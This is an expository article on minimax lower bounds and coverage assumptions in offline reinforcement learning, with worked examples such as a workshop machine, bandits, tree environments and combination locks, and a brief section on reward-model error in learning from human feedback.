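# Minimax lower bounds for offline reinforcement learning without sufficient coverage

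## Background: learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. After each action, the situation changes and the learner receives a reward, and the aim is to make the total reward large. In the usual online setting, the learner can try an action and see what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, it must choose a way of acting from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, and it cannot collect more data. Offline learning is mostly of interest in fields such as medicine, robotics and self-driving cars, where trial and error is slow, expensive or dangerous.

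The people who produced the dataset were usually not trying to help a later learner, and the best decisions may be rare in it or missing. Theorists use upper and lower bounds to measure how much harder this makes learning. An upper bound is a proof that a particular algorithm succeeds on every problem in some class once it has a stated number of samples. A minimax lower bound is a proof that, with fewer than a stated number of samples, every possible algorithm does badly on some problem in the class. Both bounds depend heavily on assumptions about the data and the learner's prior knowledge.

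### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a) with values between 0 and 1, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s.

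*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) covers the two most common versions of the problem. In the finite-horizon version, an episode lasts H steps, and the return is the sum of the H rewards. In the discounted version, the process never ends, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), then takes the place of H. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10, so if each reward is at most 1, no policy can have a return above 10.

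Suppose a machine in a workshop is either worn or good, and each morning an operator either runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine earns 1 and leaves it good. Running a worn machine earns 0.4 and leaves it worn. Repairing earns nothing, turns a worn machine into a good one with probability 0.9, and otherwise changes nothing. The machine starts worn, and the episode lasts H = 2 days.

The value function V of a policy gives the expected total reward from a given state onward. The function Q does the same for a state and a first action, with the policy taking over afterwards. A star marks the versions that belong to the best policy, π⋆. The Bellman equation ties each step to the next:

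Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ maxₐ′ Q⋆ₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over the next state s′, and Q⋆ is zero after the last step, so we can solve the equation backwards. On the second morning only the immediate reward matters, so running is best. It is worth 1 if the machine is good and 0.4 if it is worn. On the first morning, running is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while repairing is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. The best policy is therefore to repair first and then run.

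Regret is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner outputs, J(π⋆) − J(π̂). An operator who runs the worn machine on both mornings has a regret of 0.94 − 0.8 = 0.14. Regret can grow with the horizon. In the discounted version with γ = 0.9, running the worn machine forever returns 4 and repairing it until it is good returns about 8.9, so the regret is about 4.9. Many papers call this gap suboptimality and reserve "regret" for the loss an online learner accumulates while learning. Some results compare the learner's policy with one other than the best, such as the best policy that the data contain. The policy used for comparison is called the comparator policy.

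### The dataset

An offline dataset consists of n tuples (s, a, r, s′), each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. In the workshop example, one tuple might be (worn, repair, 0, good). Researchers usually assume that the pairs (s, a) are drawn independently from a data distribution μ, and that the environment then generates the reward and the next state.

Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, contrasts independent tuples with complete episodes, in which somebody follows a behaviour policy from the first step to the last and records the whole trajectory. A learner can cut a trajectory into tuples but cannot rebuild trajectories from independent tuples, because it sees one machine on a first morning and a different machine on a second. It therefore cannot add up what a single machine earned. Independent sampling also allows μ to include states that no policy could reach from the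 start, which complete episodes rule out. In an intermediate case, tuples are drawn independently from a mixture of admissible distributions. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a distribution admissible if some policy produces it at some step. These distinctions matter because, by Che's account, at least one impossibility result for independent tuples does not hold when the data are whole trajectories.

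### Coverage

Write d^π(s, a) for how often policy π visits the pair (s, a). The coverage coefficient of π is the largest ratio between these visits and the data:

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

A ratio of 0/0 counts as 0. If π visits a pair that has zero frequency under μ, C(π) is infinite. Both sets of frequencies sum to one, so C(π) is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the data frequencies match the policy's exactly.

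Consider only the first morning, and suppose the operators in the workshop's logs ran the worn machine 90% of the time and repaired it 10% of the time. A policy that always repairs has a coefficient of 1/0.1 = 10, and one that always runs the machine has a coefficient of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability has a coefficient of 5, the larger of 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1. Dividing the total number of samples by the coefficient gives the approximate number of useful ones. For the policy that always repairs, about 1,000/10 = 100 of 1,000 tuples are useful because they concern repairs.

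Suppose the example also includes a second morning, when the operators always ran the machine. The machine is good that morning in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the logs. Under the best policy, it is good 90% of the time, so the ratio there is 0.9/0.09 = 10 again. No log contains a repair on the second morning, so any policy that makes one has an infinite coefficient.

| Policy | Return | Regret | Coverage coefficient |
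|---|---|---|---|
| Run, then run | 0.80 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| Repair, then run | 0.94 | 0 | 10 |
| Run, then repair | 0.40 | 0.54 | infinite |
| Repair, then repair | 0 | 0.94 | infinite |

These figures take the largest ratio over the two steps. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) does the same for the discounted version, whereas Chen and colleagues first average a policy's visits over time with weights (1−γ)γᵗ. The difference rarely affects the argument.

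Full coverage, also called all-policy concentrability, means that one finite C bounds the coefficient of every policy. Single-policy coverage requires a finite coefficient for only one comparator policy, usually the best. Full coverage therefore implies single-policy coverage. The converse is false, since the workshop logs have single-policy coverage with C = 10 but not full coverage.

Full coverage is a demanding assumption. Che gives the example of Go, where almost every combination of position and move is reached by some policy, so the data must cover almost all of them. Spreading the data evenly over all state-action pairs makes every coefficient finite, but a policy that spends its time on a single pair then has a coefficient equal to the number of pairs, so C still grows with the size of the problem. Single-policy coverage is a much more plausible property of real data. It is mainly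 useful to pessimistic algorithms, which choose the policy whose worst plausible value, given the data, is highest.

Feature coverage, by contrast, is defined using a d-dimensional vector φ(s, a), of length at most one, that describes each pair. The feature covariance matrix is the average of φφᵀ over the data, and its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. Feature coverage holds when that eigenvalue stays above a stated positive number. The idea comes from regression, where data that vary in every direction determine the coefficients of an unknown function that is linear in φ. These coefficients give predictions even for pairs absent from the data.

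Foster and colleagues describe feature coverage as strictly weaker than full coverage. Full coverage with coefficient C means that μ gives each pair at least 1/C of the weight that any policy gives it. The smallest eigenvalue under μ is therefore at least 1/C of the smallest eigenvalue under any policy's visits, so if some policy explores every direction, the data cover every direction too.

Feature coverage and single-policy coverage have no such ordering, since either can hold without the other. Suppose the worn machine has a third action, a partial repair, and the features are (1, 0) for running, (0, 1) for repairing and (0.6, 0.8) for the partial repair. If the data split evenly between running and repairing, the smallest eigenvalue is 1/2, the highest value possible in two dimensions, but a comparator that chooses the partial repair has an infinite coefficient. If the data instead contain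 only partial repairs, that comparator has a coefficient of exactly 1, but the smallest eigenvalue is 0 because all the features lie on one line.

### What the learner knows in advance

When there are too many states to keep a table of values, a learner has to generalize, so theorists give it a class F of candidate functions, such as all linear functions of φ or all settings of a neural network. Realizability means that F contains the true function, typically Q⋆. All-policy realizability is stronger and requires F to contain the Q-function of every policy. Realizability is the standard assumption in ordinary regression, where realizability and feature coverage together are enough for learning from a reasonable number of samples.

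Reinforcement learning has an extra difficulty, because no tuple contains a value of Q⋆. The learner has to manufacture its own targets. Define the Bellman update of a function f as

(𝒯f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ f(s′, a′) ]

In the discounted version, Q⋆ is the only function that this update leaves unchanged. Fitted Q-iteration, the representative algorithm in Chen and Jiang's analysis, starts from some f in F, labels each pair in the data with r + γ maxₐ′ f(s′, a′), fits a new function in F to these labels by least squares, and repeats. The correct solution to each regression is 𝒯f. If F does not contain 𝒯f, the fitted function has some error, which carries over into the next round's labels. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring F to contain 𝒯f for every f in F.

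Searching F directly for a function that agrees with its own labels, again by least squares, avoids the iteration but goes wrong even with unlimited data, as Chen and Jiang show. The expected loss is the squared difference between f and 𝒯f plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value, and the second term penalizes functions for real randomness in the transitions. In the two-morning workshop, where nothing is discounted, repairing a worn machine leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and of 0.4 with probability 0.1. The variance is 0.0324, so the true Q⋆ incurs that loss at this state-action pair, while a false function that values good and worn machines equally has no variance penalty. One can estimate the variance with a second class of functions and subtract it, but this moves the requirement to the second class, which has to contain 𝒯f for every f in F.

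Adding functions to a class preserves realizability but can break completeness. Realizability requires only that the class contain Q⋆, while completeness requires it to contain the Bellman update of every member. Suppose a good machine can only run, with reward 1 and γ = 0.9. Its true value is 10, and the class whose only member is 10 is complete, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If we add the function 0, the class must also contain its update, 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and so on. These values approach 10 but never reach it, so no finite number of additions restores completeness. Using a bigger model, the usual remedy for one that is too small, can therefore break the assumption on which the guarantee rests.

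For finite classes, completeness is also stronger than realizability, because it implies that the class contains Q⋆. Repeated Bellman updates of any member stay in a complete class and converge to Q⋆, and a sequence in a finite class can converge to Q⋆ only if it reaches Q⋆.

### What a minimax lower bound states

Fix a class 𝓜 of environments that satisfy some list of assumptions, and a number of samples n. A minimax lower bound of ε states that for every algorithm there is an environment in 𝓜 on which its expected regret is at least ε. In symbols:

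inf over algorithms, sup over M in 𝓜, of E[ J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ] ≥ ε

In a minimax lower bound, the hard environment can depend on the algorithm. No single environment is hard for every algorithm, because an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs "repair, then run" has zero regret in the workshop. The difficulty comes from a class of environments that produce similar data but require different policies. The bound does not determine how algorithms perform on typical problems. It also applies only to the stated class, and it may no longer hold under an extra assumption that excludes the hard environments.

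Proofs often use hypothesis testing, because a learner that did well on every member of the class could also tell the members apart. Chen and colleagues define the minimax probability of error as the lowest worst-case chance of naming the wrong member that any test can achieve. For two candidates, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, gives a lower bound on this error. The divergence adds up over independent samples. If each sample contributes 0.001, the total after 1,000 samples is 1, and every test still errs with probability at least 14% under one of the two candidates. If each sample contributes nothing, the bound is 50% at any sample size.

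A lower bound matters most when it rules out sample-efficient learning. In Foster and colleagues' definition, which assumes full coverage, an algorithm is sample-efficient if it reaches regret ε with a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), the coverage coefficient C and the logarithm of the class size, log |F|. In the finite-horizon version, H replaces the effective horizon, and for linear classes the dimension d replaces log |F|. Because the dependence is on the logarithm, a class of a million candidate functions contributes a factor of only about 14. The definition deliberately leaves out the number of states, which can be enormous. For example, a state that consists of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take some 10⁹⁴ values. A lower bound therefore rules out sample efficiency if the required number of samples grows with a power of the number of states,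 or exponentially in one of the permitted quantities.

### Rewards that the learner must estimate

So far the data have included the reward. In many applications nobody can write the reward down, and people supply ratings or comparisons instead. A reward model is a function that a learner fits to such judgments and then uses as the reward when it optimizes a policy. The best-known use is in training language models, where the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and many analyses treat the episode as a single step. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard statistical model of comparisons, due to Bradley and Terry. The probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is

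P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 2 gives 88%. The learner chooses the r that makes the observed comparisons most likely. The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

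Fitting a reward model is supervised learning, so the model is naturally judged by its average error on the data distribution, while the resulting policy is judged by its regret. Error–regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low error on its data distribution but the policy optimized against it has high regret. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) construct a small example in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A language model nearly always gives a good output, with true reward 0, but with a small probability gives one of several bad outputs, with true reward −1. The reward model scores the good output correctly and overrates the bad ones. If the probability of a bad output is 0.001 and the reward model scores each bad output +1, its mean squared error on the language model's outputs is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004. A policy that maximizes the learned reward, however, gives only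 bad outputs and has a regret of 1, the whole range of the true reward.

Coverage of the best policy gives no protection in this example. The best policy always gives the good output, so its coefficient is 1/0.999, barely above 1. The policy that scores highest under the reward model has a coefficient of 1,000 if it chooses among the bad outputs in proportion to how often they occur, and optimization is what moved it to those outputs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such misspecification as "decision-dependent", meaning that the choice of policy determines where the reward model has to extrapolate.

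## How missing data force regret

The simplest lower bounds concern a bandit, a problem with one state and one step. Its actions are called arms. A policy is a choice of arm, and all the difficulty comes from what the dataset contains.

### Two environments with the same data

Suppose arm 1 always pays 1/2 and all n records in the dataset are pulls of arm 1. Arm 2 pays 0 in one environment and 1 in another. Since nobody has tried arm 2, both environments produce the same dataset.

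Let p be the probability that a learning rule picks arm 2 after seeing these data. This probability may depend on n, but it is the same in both environments because the rule receives the same data in both. If arm 2 pays 0, arm 1 is the better choice and the regret is p/2. If arm 2 pays 1, the regret is (1−p)/2. The two regrets add up to 1/2, so the larger one is at least 1/4. A rule that tosses a fair coin has a regret of 1/4 in both environments, and any other value of p gives a larger regret in one of them. The bound of 1/4 holds for any number of records.

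This is the simplest case of Le Cam's two-point method. If the unknown choice comes up in only a fraction q of decisions and the learner acts optimally in the rest, the worst-case regret is at least q/4.

The argument fails under single-policy coverage. If arm 2 gives a reward of 1, the best policy always picks an arm that never appears in the data, so its coverage coefficient is infinite and the assumption excludes that environment. Only the environment where arm 2 gives 0 remains, and a rule that always picks arm 1 has no regret there. Prior knowledge about rewards can also exclude the environment where arm 2 gives 1. For example, a learner who knows that no arm gives more than 1/2 can safely pick arm 1.

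### Data that are rare but not missing

Now suppose the dataset contains a few pulls of arm 2. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses two environments to prove its lower bound for bandits. In both, each record is a pull of arm 2 with probability 1/C and of arm 1 otherwise, and each pull pays 0 or 1. Arm 1 pays 1 with probability 1/2. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability 1/2 − δ in one environment and 1/2 + δ in the other. When C is at least 2, the best policy has a coverage coefficient of at most C in both environments, so single-policy coverage no longer excludes either.

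Picking the wrong arm costs δ in both environments, and the question is how often a rule must pick it. Pulls of arm 1 have the same distribution in both and contribute nothing to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two datasets. A pull of arm 2 contributes 2δ ln[(1/2 + δ)/(1/2 − δ)], which is about 8δ². Only a share 1/C of the records are pulls of arm 2, so the total divergence D is about 8nδ²/C. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, every rule then picks the wrong arm with probability at least e^(−D)/4 in one of the environments. Therefore

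worst-case regret ≥ (δ/4) · exp(−8nδ²/C)

The proof works for any δ. If δ is small, a mistake causes little regret, and if δ is large, the data make it easy to tell which environment produced them. The bound is largest at δ = ¼√(C/n), where D equals 1/2 and the bound is about 0.038 · √(C/n).

If C = 100 and n = 10,000, the data contain about 100 pulls of arm 2, and the compromise is δ = 0.025, so arm 2 pays off either 47.5% or 52.5% of the time. The average of 100 pulls has a standard error of 0.05, which equals the gap between the two possible payoff rates. Every rule picks the worse arm with probability at least 15% in one of the environments, so its regret there is at least 0.15 × 0.025, or about 0.0038. The bound is fairly tight for this kind of problem, because a rule that picks arm 2 whenever its average exceeds 1/2 has a regret of at most about 0.0085, whatever δ is.

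This bound falls as data accumulate, unlike the bound of 1/4, but a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many records. If C exceeds n, the dataset contains on average less than one pull of arm 2, and the bound becomes a constant, as it was when the data had no pulls of arm 2.

### How close pessimism comes to the bounds

The standard pessimistic method for such problems is the lower-confidence-bound algorithm, or LCB. It takes the average reward r̂(a) of each arm, subtracts a penalty b(a) and picks the arm with the highest result. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty

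b(a) = √( ln(2A/α) / (2N(a)) )

where A is the number of arms, N(a) is the number of pulls of arm a, and α is the tolerated probability that some arm's true mean differs from its average by more than the penalty. They set α = 1/n. An arm without any pulls gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

The guarantee follows in one line. Suppose that every true mean r(a) does lie within b(a) of the average, and let a⋆ be the best arm and â the arm that LCB picks. Then

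r(a⋆) ≤ [r̂(a⋆) − b(a⋆)] + 2b(a⋆) ≤ [r̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a⋆) ≤ r(â) + 2b(a⋆)

The middle step holds because â has the highest penalized average. The regret is therefore at most twice the penalty of the best arm, however uncertain the other arms are. Under single-policy coverage, the best arm has at least about n/C pulls, so the regret is of order √(C/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

The greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest average, has no such guarantee. In a construction by Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best arm receives 10 of every 11 pulls, and the rest are spread over n³ inferior arms, where n is the total number of pulls. Suppose n = 500, the best arm always gives a reward of 0.6, and each of the 125 million others gives 0.63 or 0 with equal probability. About 45 of the inferior arms appear in the data, nearly all of them once, and almost certainly at least one of them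 gave 0.63. The greedy rule picks such an arm, whose true mean is 0.315, and has a regret of 0.285. LCB subtracts about 3.6 from the average of an arm with one pull and only 0.17 from that of the best arm, so it picks the best arm.

Pessimism can increase regret in easier problems. In the example with C = 100 and n = 10,000, the penalty is about 0.23 for arm 2 and 0.02 for arm 1, so LCB picks arm 2 only if arm 2's average is at least 0.21 higher than arm 1's. If arm 2 is truly better by 0.1, LCB still picks arm 1 about 98% of the time. Its regret is then about 0.1, far above the simple rule's 0.0085. A difference of this size is consistent with LCB being optimal "up to constants and logarithms".

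Rashidinejad and colleagues extend the comparison to discounted Markov decision processes and to contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a context, such as a patient's symptoms, before picking an action. In the table, S is the number of contexts or states, and all entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Coverage | Lower bound for every algorithm | Guarantee for LCB |
|---|---|---|---|
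| Bandit | C ≥ 2 | √(C/n) | √(C/n) |
| Bandit | 1 < C < 2 | exp(−(2−C) · ln(2/(C−1)) · n) | √(C/n) |
| Contextual bandit, S ≥ 2 | C ≥ 1 | √(S(C−1)/n) + S/n | √(S(C−1)/n) + S/n |
| Decision process | C within about 1/n of 1 | √(S(C−1)/((1−γ)³n)) + S/((1−γ)²n) | S/((1−γ)⁴n) |
| Decision process | larger C | √(S(C−1)/((1−γ)³n)) + S/((1−γ)²n) | √(SC/((1−γ)⁵n)) |

In a bandit with C below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half of the expected pulls, so one can ignore the rewards and pick the most-pulled arm. At C = 1.5 and n = 1,000, the regret of this rule is below 10⁻²⁵, while √(C/n) is about 0.04. The same rule fails completely when C is above 2. LCB behaves like this rule if its penalty is very large and like the greedy rule if its penalty is very small. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting is optimal both for C below 2 and for C above 2.

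With two or more contexts the exponential rate disappears, because some contexts may be absent from the data. Suppose an expert who always acts correctly produced all n = 10,000 records, so that C = 1, and each of 100 rare contexts occurs with probability 1/10,000. Each rare context then has about a 37% chance of being absent from the data. If one of two actions in an absent context gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, the learner has to guess and loses 1/2 on average. The expected regret from these contexts is 100 × 0.0001 × 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.0018. This loss produces the S/n term, by the same two-environment argument with a small q.

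The other term contains C − 1 because wrong actions can make up at most 1 − 1/C of the data. They can appear about as often as the best action, or more often, only in contexts whose total probability is of order C − 1. In all other contexts the best action appears far more often than the others, so its penalty is much smaller and LCB picks it. Picking the most frequent action in every context does not work, because the wrong actions can be concentrated in a few contexts. For any C between 1 and 2, there is a problem in which the regret of that rule stays at C − 1 (0.1 when C = 1.1) or more even with unlimited data.

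In a decision process, LCB subtracts its penalty inside each Bellman update, so a poorly covered state-action pair also lowers the estimated value of the states that lead to it. The guarantee of Rashidinejad and colleagues requires more samples than the lower bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. The gap is wider when C is slightly above 1, because the guarantee scales with C and the lower bound with C − 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that LCB is optimal for every C and verified the dependence on C in a three-step example. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) removed the 1/(1−γ)² gap with a Bernstein-style penalty, which depends on the estimated variance of the next state's value instead of its largest possible size. This version of LCB has the best possible sample complexity at every target accuracy, in both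 the discounted and the finite-horizon settings.

### What pessimism can compete with

The proof for LCB does not require a⋆ to be the best arm, so r(a) − r(â) is at most 2b(a) for any comparator a. If a has many pulls, LCB does nearly as well as a or better. If a has none, the penalty is 1 and the bound is trivial, because the regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. The best guarantee therefore balances an arm's quality against its coverage. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) bounds the regret by the smallest value, over all arms, of the arm's shortfall plus twice its penalty. Suppose that the best arm has no pulls, but another arm is worse by only 0.05 and has a penalty of 0.02. The regret of LCB is then at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09. The inequality requires only valid error bars, so it also holds for an estimated reward model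 that has them.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, give a similar guarantee for large state spaces. Their algorithms estimate how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and assign a value of 0 to every pair below a threshold, both in the Bellman update and when choosing the final policy. The resulting policy performs nearly as well as the best policy that rarely leaves the well-covered pairs. Some earlier methods checked only how often an action occurs given the state, not how often the pair occurs. If a state occurs once in the data, its single recorded action has an estimated probability of 100%, so these methods accept it. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues ran each method 100 times on two small test problems. Earlier methods often missed the best policy once rare transitions appeared in the data, and recovered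 only with much larger datasets.

Pessimism does not stand out on worst-case regret alone. In the example where nobody has tried arm 2, LCB picks arm 1 and has a regret of 1/2 if arm 2 gives a reward of 1. That is twice the worst-case regret of choosing an arm by coin toss. An optimistic rule would pick arm 2 and also have a worst-case regret of 1/2.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, fix the number of pulls nᵢ of each arm and study rules that pick the arm with the highest average reward plus w/√nᵢ. A negative w gives pessimism, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive w gives optimism. Every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order 1/√(min nᵢ), and every rule in this family matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, as long as |w| is not too large. The worst case depends on the least-explored arm, whose true mean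 may be higher or lower than its observed average, and each rule does badly in one of these two cases.

This result is consistent with the example with 125 million arms, where pessimism succeeds and the greedy rule fails, because the two concern different classes of environments. Single-policy coverage requires the best arm to have many pulls, whereas Xiao, Wu and colleagues allow any arm to be the best, including one with a single pull. If the best arm were among the millions with at most one pull each, pessimism would fail as well. The worst-case criterion therefore favours pessimism only when a coverage assumption excludes the environments in which pessimism does badly.

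Comparing algorithms on individual problems does not produce an overall winner either. Pessimism does well if at least one good arm has many pulls, and optimism does well if all the bad arms have many pulls. The condition for pessimism is easier to meet. If 5 of 10 arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one pull each, the regret guarantee is better for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least 99.6%. In simulations by Xiao, Wu and colleagues, pessimism also won on a growing share of random problems as the number of arms increased. Yet they prove that for any algorithm, there are problems on which another minimax-optimal algorithm has a regret that is smaller by an arbitrarily large factor as n grows.

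They do find one criterion that favours pessimism. It divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the best arm is known. By this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a factor of about √(ln n), while neither the greedy rule nor optimism has any such bound. The criterion gives less weight to regret on problems where the data contain little information about the best arm, which may not suit applications where missed opportunities matter.

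### Environments in which no dataset is good enough

A theorem of Chen and Jiang shows that in some environments it is not possible to collect better data. They consider a complete tree with A actions at each node and a depth of H, roughly the effective horizon. Every action leads to a known child node, and only the leaves give rewards. Each leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one better leaf, where the probability is 1/2 + ε. There are A^H such environments, one for each position of the better leaf.

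The learner knows the whole tree and all the transitions. It also receives a class F that contains the Q⋆ of every environment in the family, so realizability holds. A second class contains the Bellman updates of every function in F under every environment in the family, which provides the form of completeness that the two-class method requires. Both classes are small by the usual measure, since ln |F| is H ln A and the logarithm of the second class's size is at most 2H ln A. The learner can infer from them only that the environment belongs to the family, which it could know anyway.

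The learner must still find one slightly better arm among A^H arms, which takes on the order of A^H/ε² samples. With two actions and a depth of 20, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, while ln |F| is about 14. For ε = 0.1, the learner needs on the order of 100 million samples. As the tree grows deeper, this number eventually exceeds any polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions, the logarithms of the class sizes and 1/ε.

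The theorem holds for every data distribution, including the most favourable one, which ignores the inner nodes and spreads the records evenly over the leaves. Even then, each leaf receives only a fraction 1/A^H of the records. Under any other distribution, some leaf receives a smaller share, and that leaf may be the good one. The policy that goes straight to this leaf has a coverage coefficient C of at least A^H. Setting the rate √(C/n) equal to ε with C = A^H again gives n = A^H/ε².

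Letting the learner explore would not help either, because exploration also needs about A^H/ε² samples in this family. All transitions are known and deterministic, so an exploring learner could gather any dataset that a designer might choose and then run any offline algorithm on it. Offline learning from a well-designed dataset is thus a special case of exploration and needs at least as many samples.

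Chen and Jiang distinguish the tree example from the trivial failure in which an adversary leaves important state-action pairs out of the data. The bandit example is of the trivial kind, since a few pulls of arm 2 would solve the problem. In the tree, policies can reach exponentially many states, and observing one gives no information about the others. Full coverage is therefore partly an assumption about the environment, because it limits how widely policies can spread across states.

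Some large environments satisfy this condition. Chen and Jiang consider problems in which a small number of hidden states generate rich observations, such as camera images of a robot's position in a maze. In these problems, there is always a data distribution for which C is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions. For a maze with 100 positions and 4 actions, this bound is 400, however many images the camera can produce.

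Completeness holds in the tree example, so the example does not show that completeness is necessary. Chen and Jiang conjectured but could not prove that realizability without completeness is insufficient when coverage is good.

### Data collected by following a policy

The tree needs an enormous number of states. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, obtain an exponential bound with very few states by restricting data collection. Someone must choose a logging policy in advance, without knowing the environment, and that policy then generates complete episodes. Choosing the policy in advance is common in medicine, for example, where a committee may have to approve a protocol before a study begins.

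Their two environments are combination locks, each with a chain of H states and a dead end. In each state of the chain, the correct action leads to the next state and all others lead to the dead end. The correct action is always the one that the logging policy chooses least often, so the policy chooses it with probability at most 1/A. Only the correct action in the last state gives a reward. This reward is random with variance 1, and its mean is 2ε in one environment and −2ε in the other.

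The rest of the argument is the two-environment method. A policy that completes the chain with probability x has a regret of 2ε(1−x) if the mean is positive and 2εx if it is negative, so its regret is at least ε in one of the two. An episode contains information about the sign only if it reaches the reward, which happens with probability at most 1/A^H. Each such episode adds 8ε² to the divergence, so after m episodes the total is at most 8mε²/A^H. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, every algorithm has a regret of at least ε with probability at least α in one of the environments, unless

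m > A^H · ln(1/(4α)) / (8ε²)

With 2 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 21 million episodes for an environment with 21 states.

The general bound is of order A^min(S−1, H)/ε². The exponent is the smaller of S − 1 and H because a chain without repeated states can be no longer than the horizon H and has at most S − 1 states besides the dead end. These lock problems are therefore exponentially hard only when both the horizon and the number of states are large.

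The difficulty arises because many unlikely choices must occur in a row before anything informative happens. It disappears if the data consist of independent tuples from a freely chosen distribution. The lock has 42 state-action pairs, and if each pair gets an equal share of the tuples, the same calculation gives a bound of only about 845 tuples. The difficulty also disappears if the experimenter can adapt. Someone who tries both actions in the first state, then both in the second, and so on, finds the way through the chain in at most 40 episodes and can use the remaining episodes to measure the reward. The logging policy cannot do this because it has to select the whole combination by chance in every episode.

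Xiao, Lee and colleagues also state an upper bound with nearly the same exponent for a logging policy that chooses all actions equally often. The exponent is right for deterministic transitions. A shortest route to any state never visits a state twice, so it has at most S − 1 steps, and the uniform policy follows it with probability at least 1/A^(S−1). For random transitions, their proof has a gap because they assume that no policy visits a state-action pair at step t more than A^min(t+1, S) times as often as the uniform policy does, where t starts at 0. Suppose there are two states, and in the first state one of two actions keeps the system there while the other leads to a dead end. The probability of staying through the tenth step is 1 for a policy that always stays and 1/1,024 for the uniform policy, so the ratio is 1,024, but the assumed limit is 4. The lower bound does not depend on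 this assumption.

Choosing another fixed logging policy without knowing the environment makes the bound worse. If the policy takes one action 90% of the time and the other 10%, the correct combination may consist entirely of the rarer actions, in which case the 2²⁰ in the bound becomes 10²⁰. For average reward over unlimited time, the required amount of data is infinite, because the best policy may depend on an event that is extremely rare in any one attempt but certain to happen eventually.

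A logging policy with a near-optimal return does not necessarily help either. In the lock with ε = 0.1, a policy that almost never reaches the end has a return of about 0, and the best possible return is 0.2. The logging policy is already within 2ε of the best, but halving this gap still takes exponentially many episodes. A logging policy helps when it reaches the states that the best policy reaches. One that chooses the correct action 90% of the time completes the 20 steps in 12% of episodes, which gives a coverage coefficient of about 8 and reduces the bound from 21 million episodes to about 165. Xiao, Lee and colleagues point out that promising results on offline benchmarks almost always come from data like this, collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider such data unrealistic and warn that it steers research towards algorithms that exploit it, such as pessimistic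 ones.

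## Errors that multiply over the horizon

In the tree and the combination lock, a record of one state-action pair gives no information about any other pair. If every value is instead a linear function of a known d-dimensional vector φ(s, a), the learner has only d unknown coefficients at each step. Data that vary in every direction determine these coefficients when there is only one step, but the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

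### Why one step is easy

Suppose an episode has a single step and the expected reward is φ(s, a)ᵀθ for an unknown θ. The data contain n samples, split equally among d state-action pairs whose feature vectors are the d coordinate directions. The estimate of each coefficient of θ is then the average of n/d rewards. If the reward noise has variance 1, the standard error of each estimate is √(d/n).

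The reward of a state-action pair that never appears in the data is no harder to predict. The prediction is a weighted sum of d independent estimates, and the squared weights add up to at most 1 because the pair's feature vector has length at most 1. The standard error is therefore again at most √(d/n), which is below 0.003 for d = 8 and n = 1,048,576. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the error in a policy's estimated return is of order √(φ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹φ₀/n), where φ₀ is the policy's average feature vector and Σ is the feature covariance matrix of the data.

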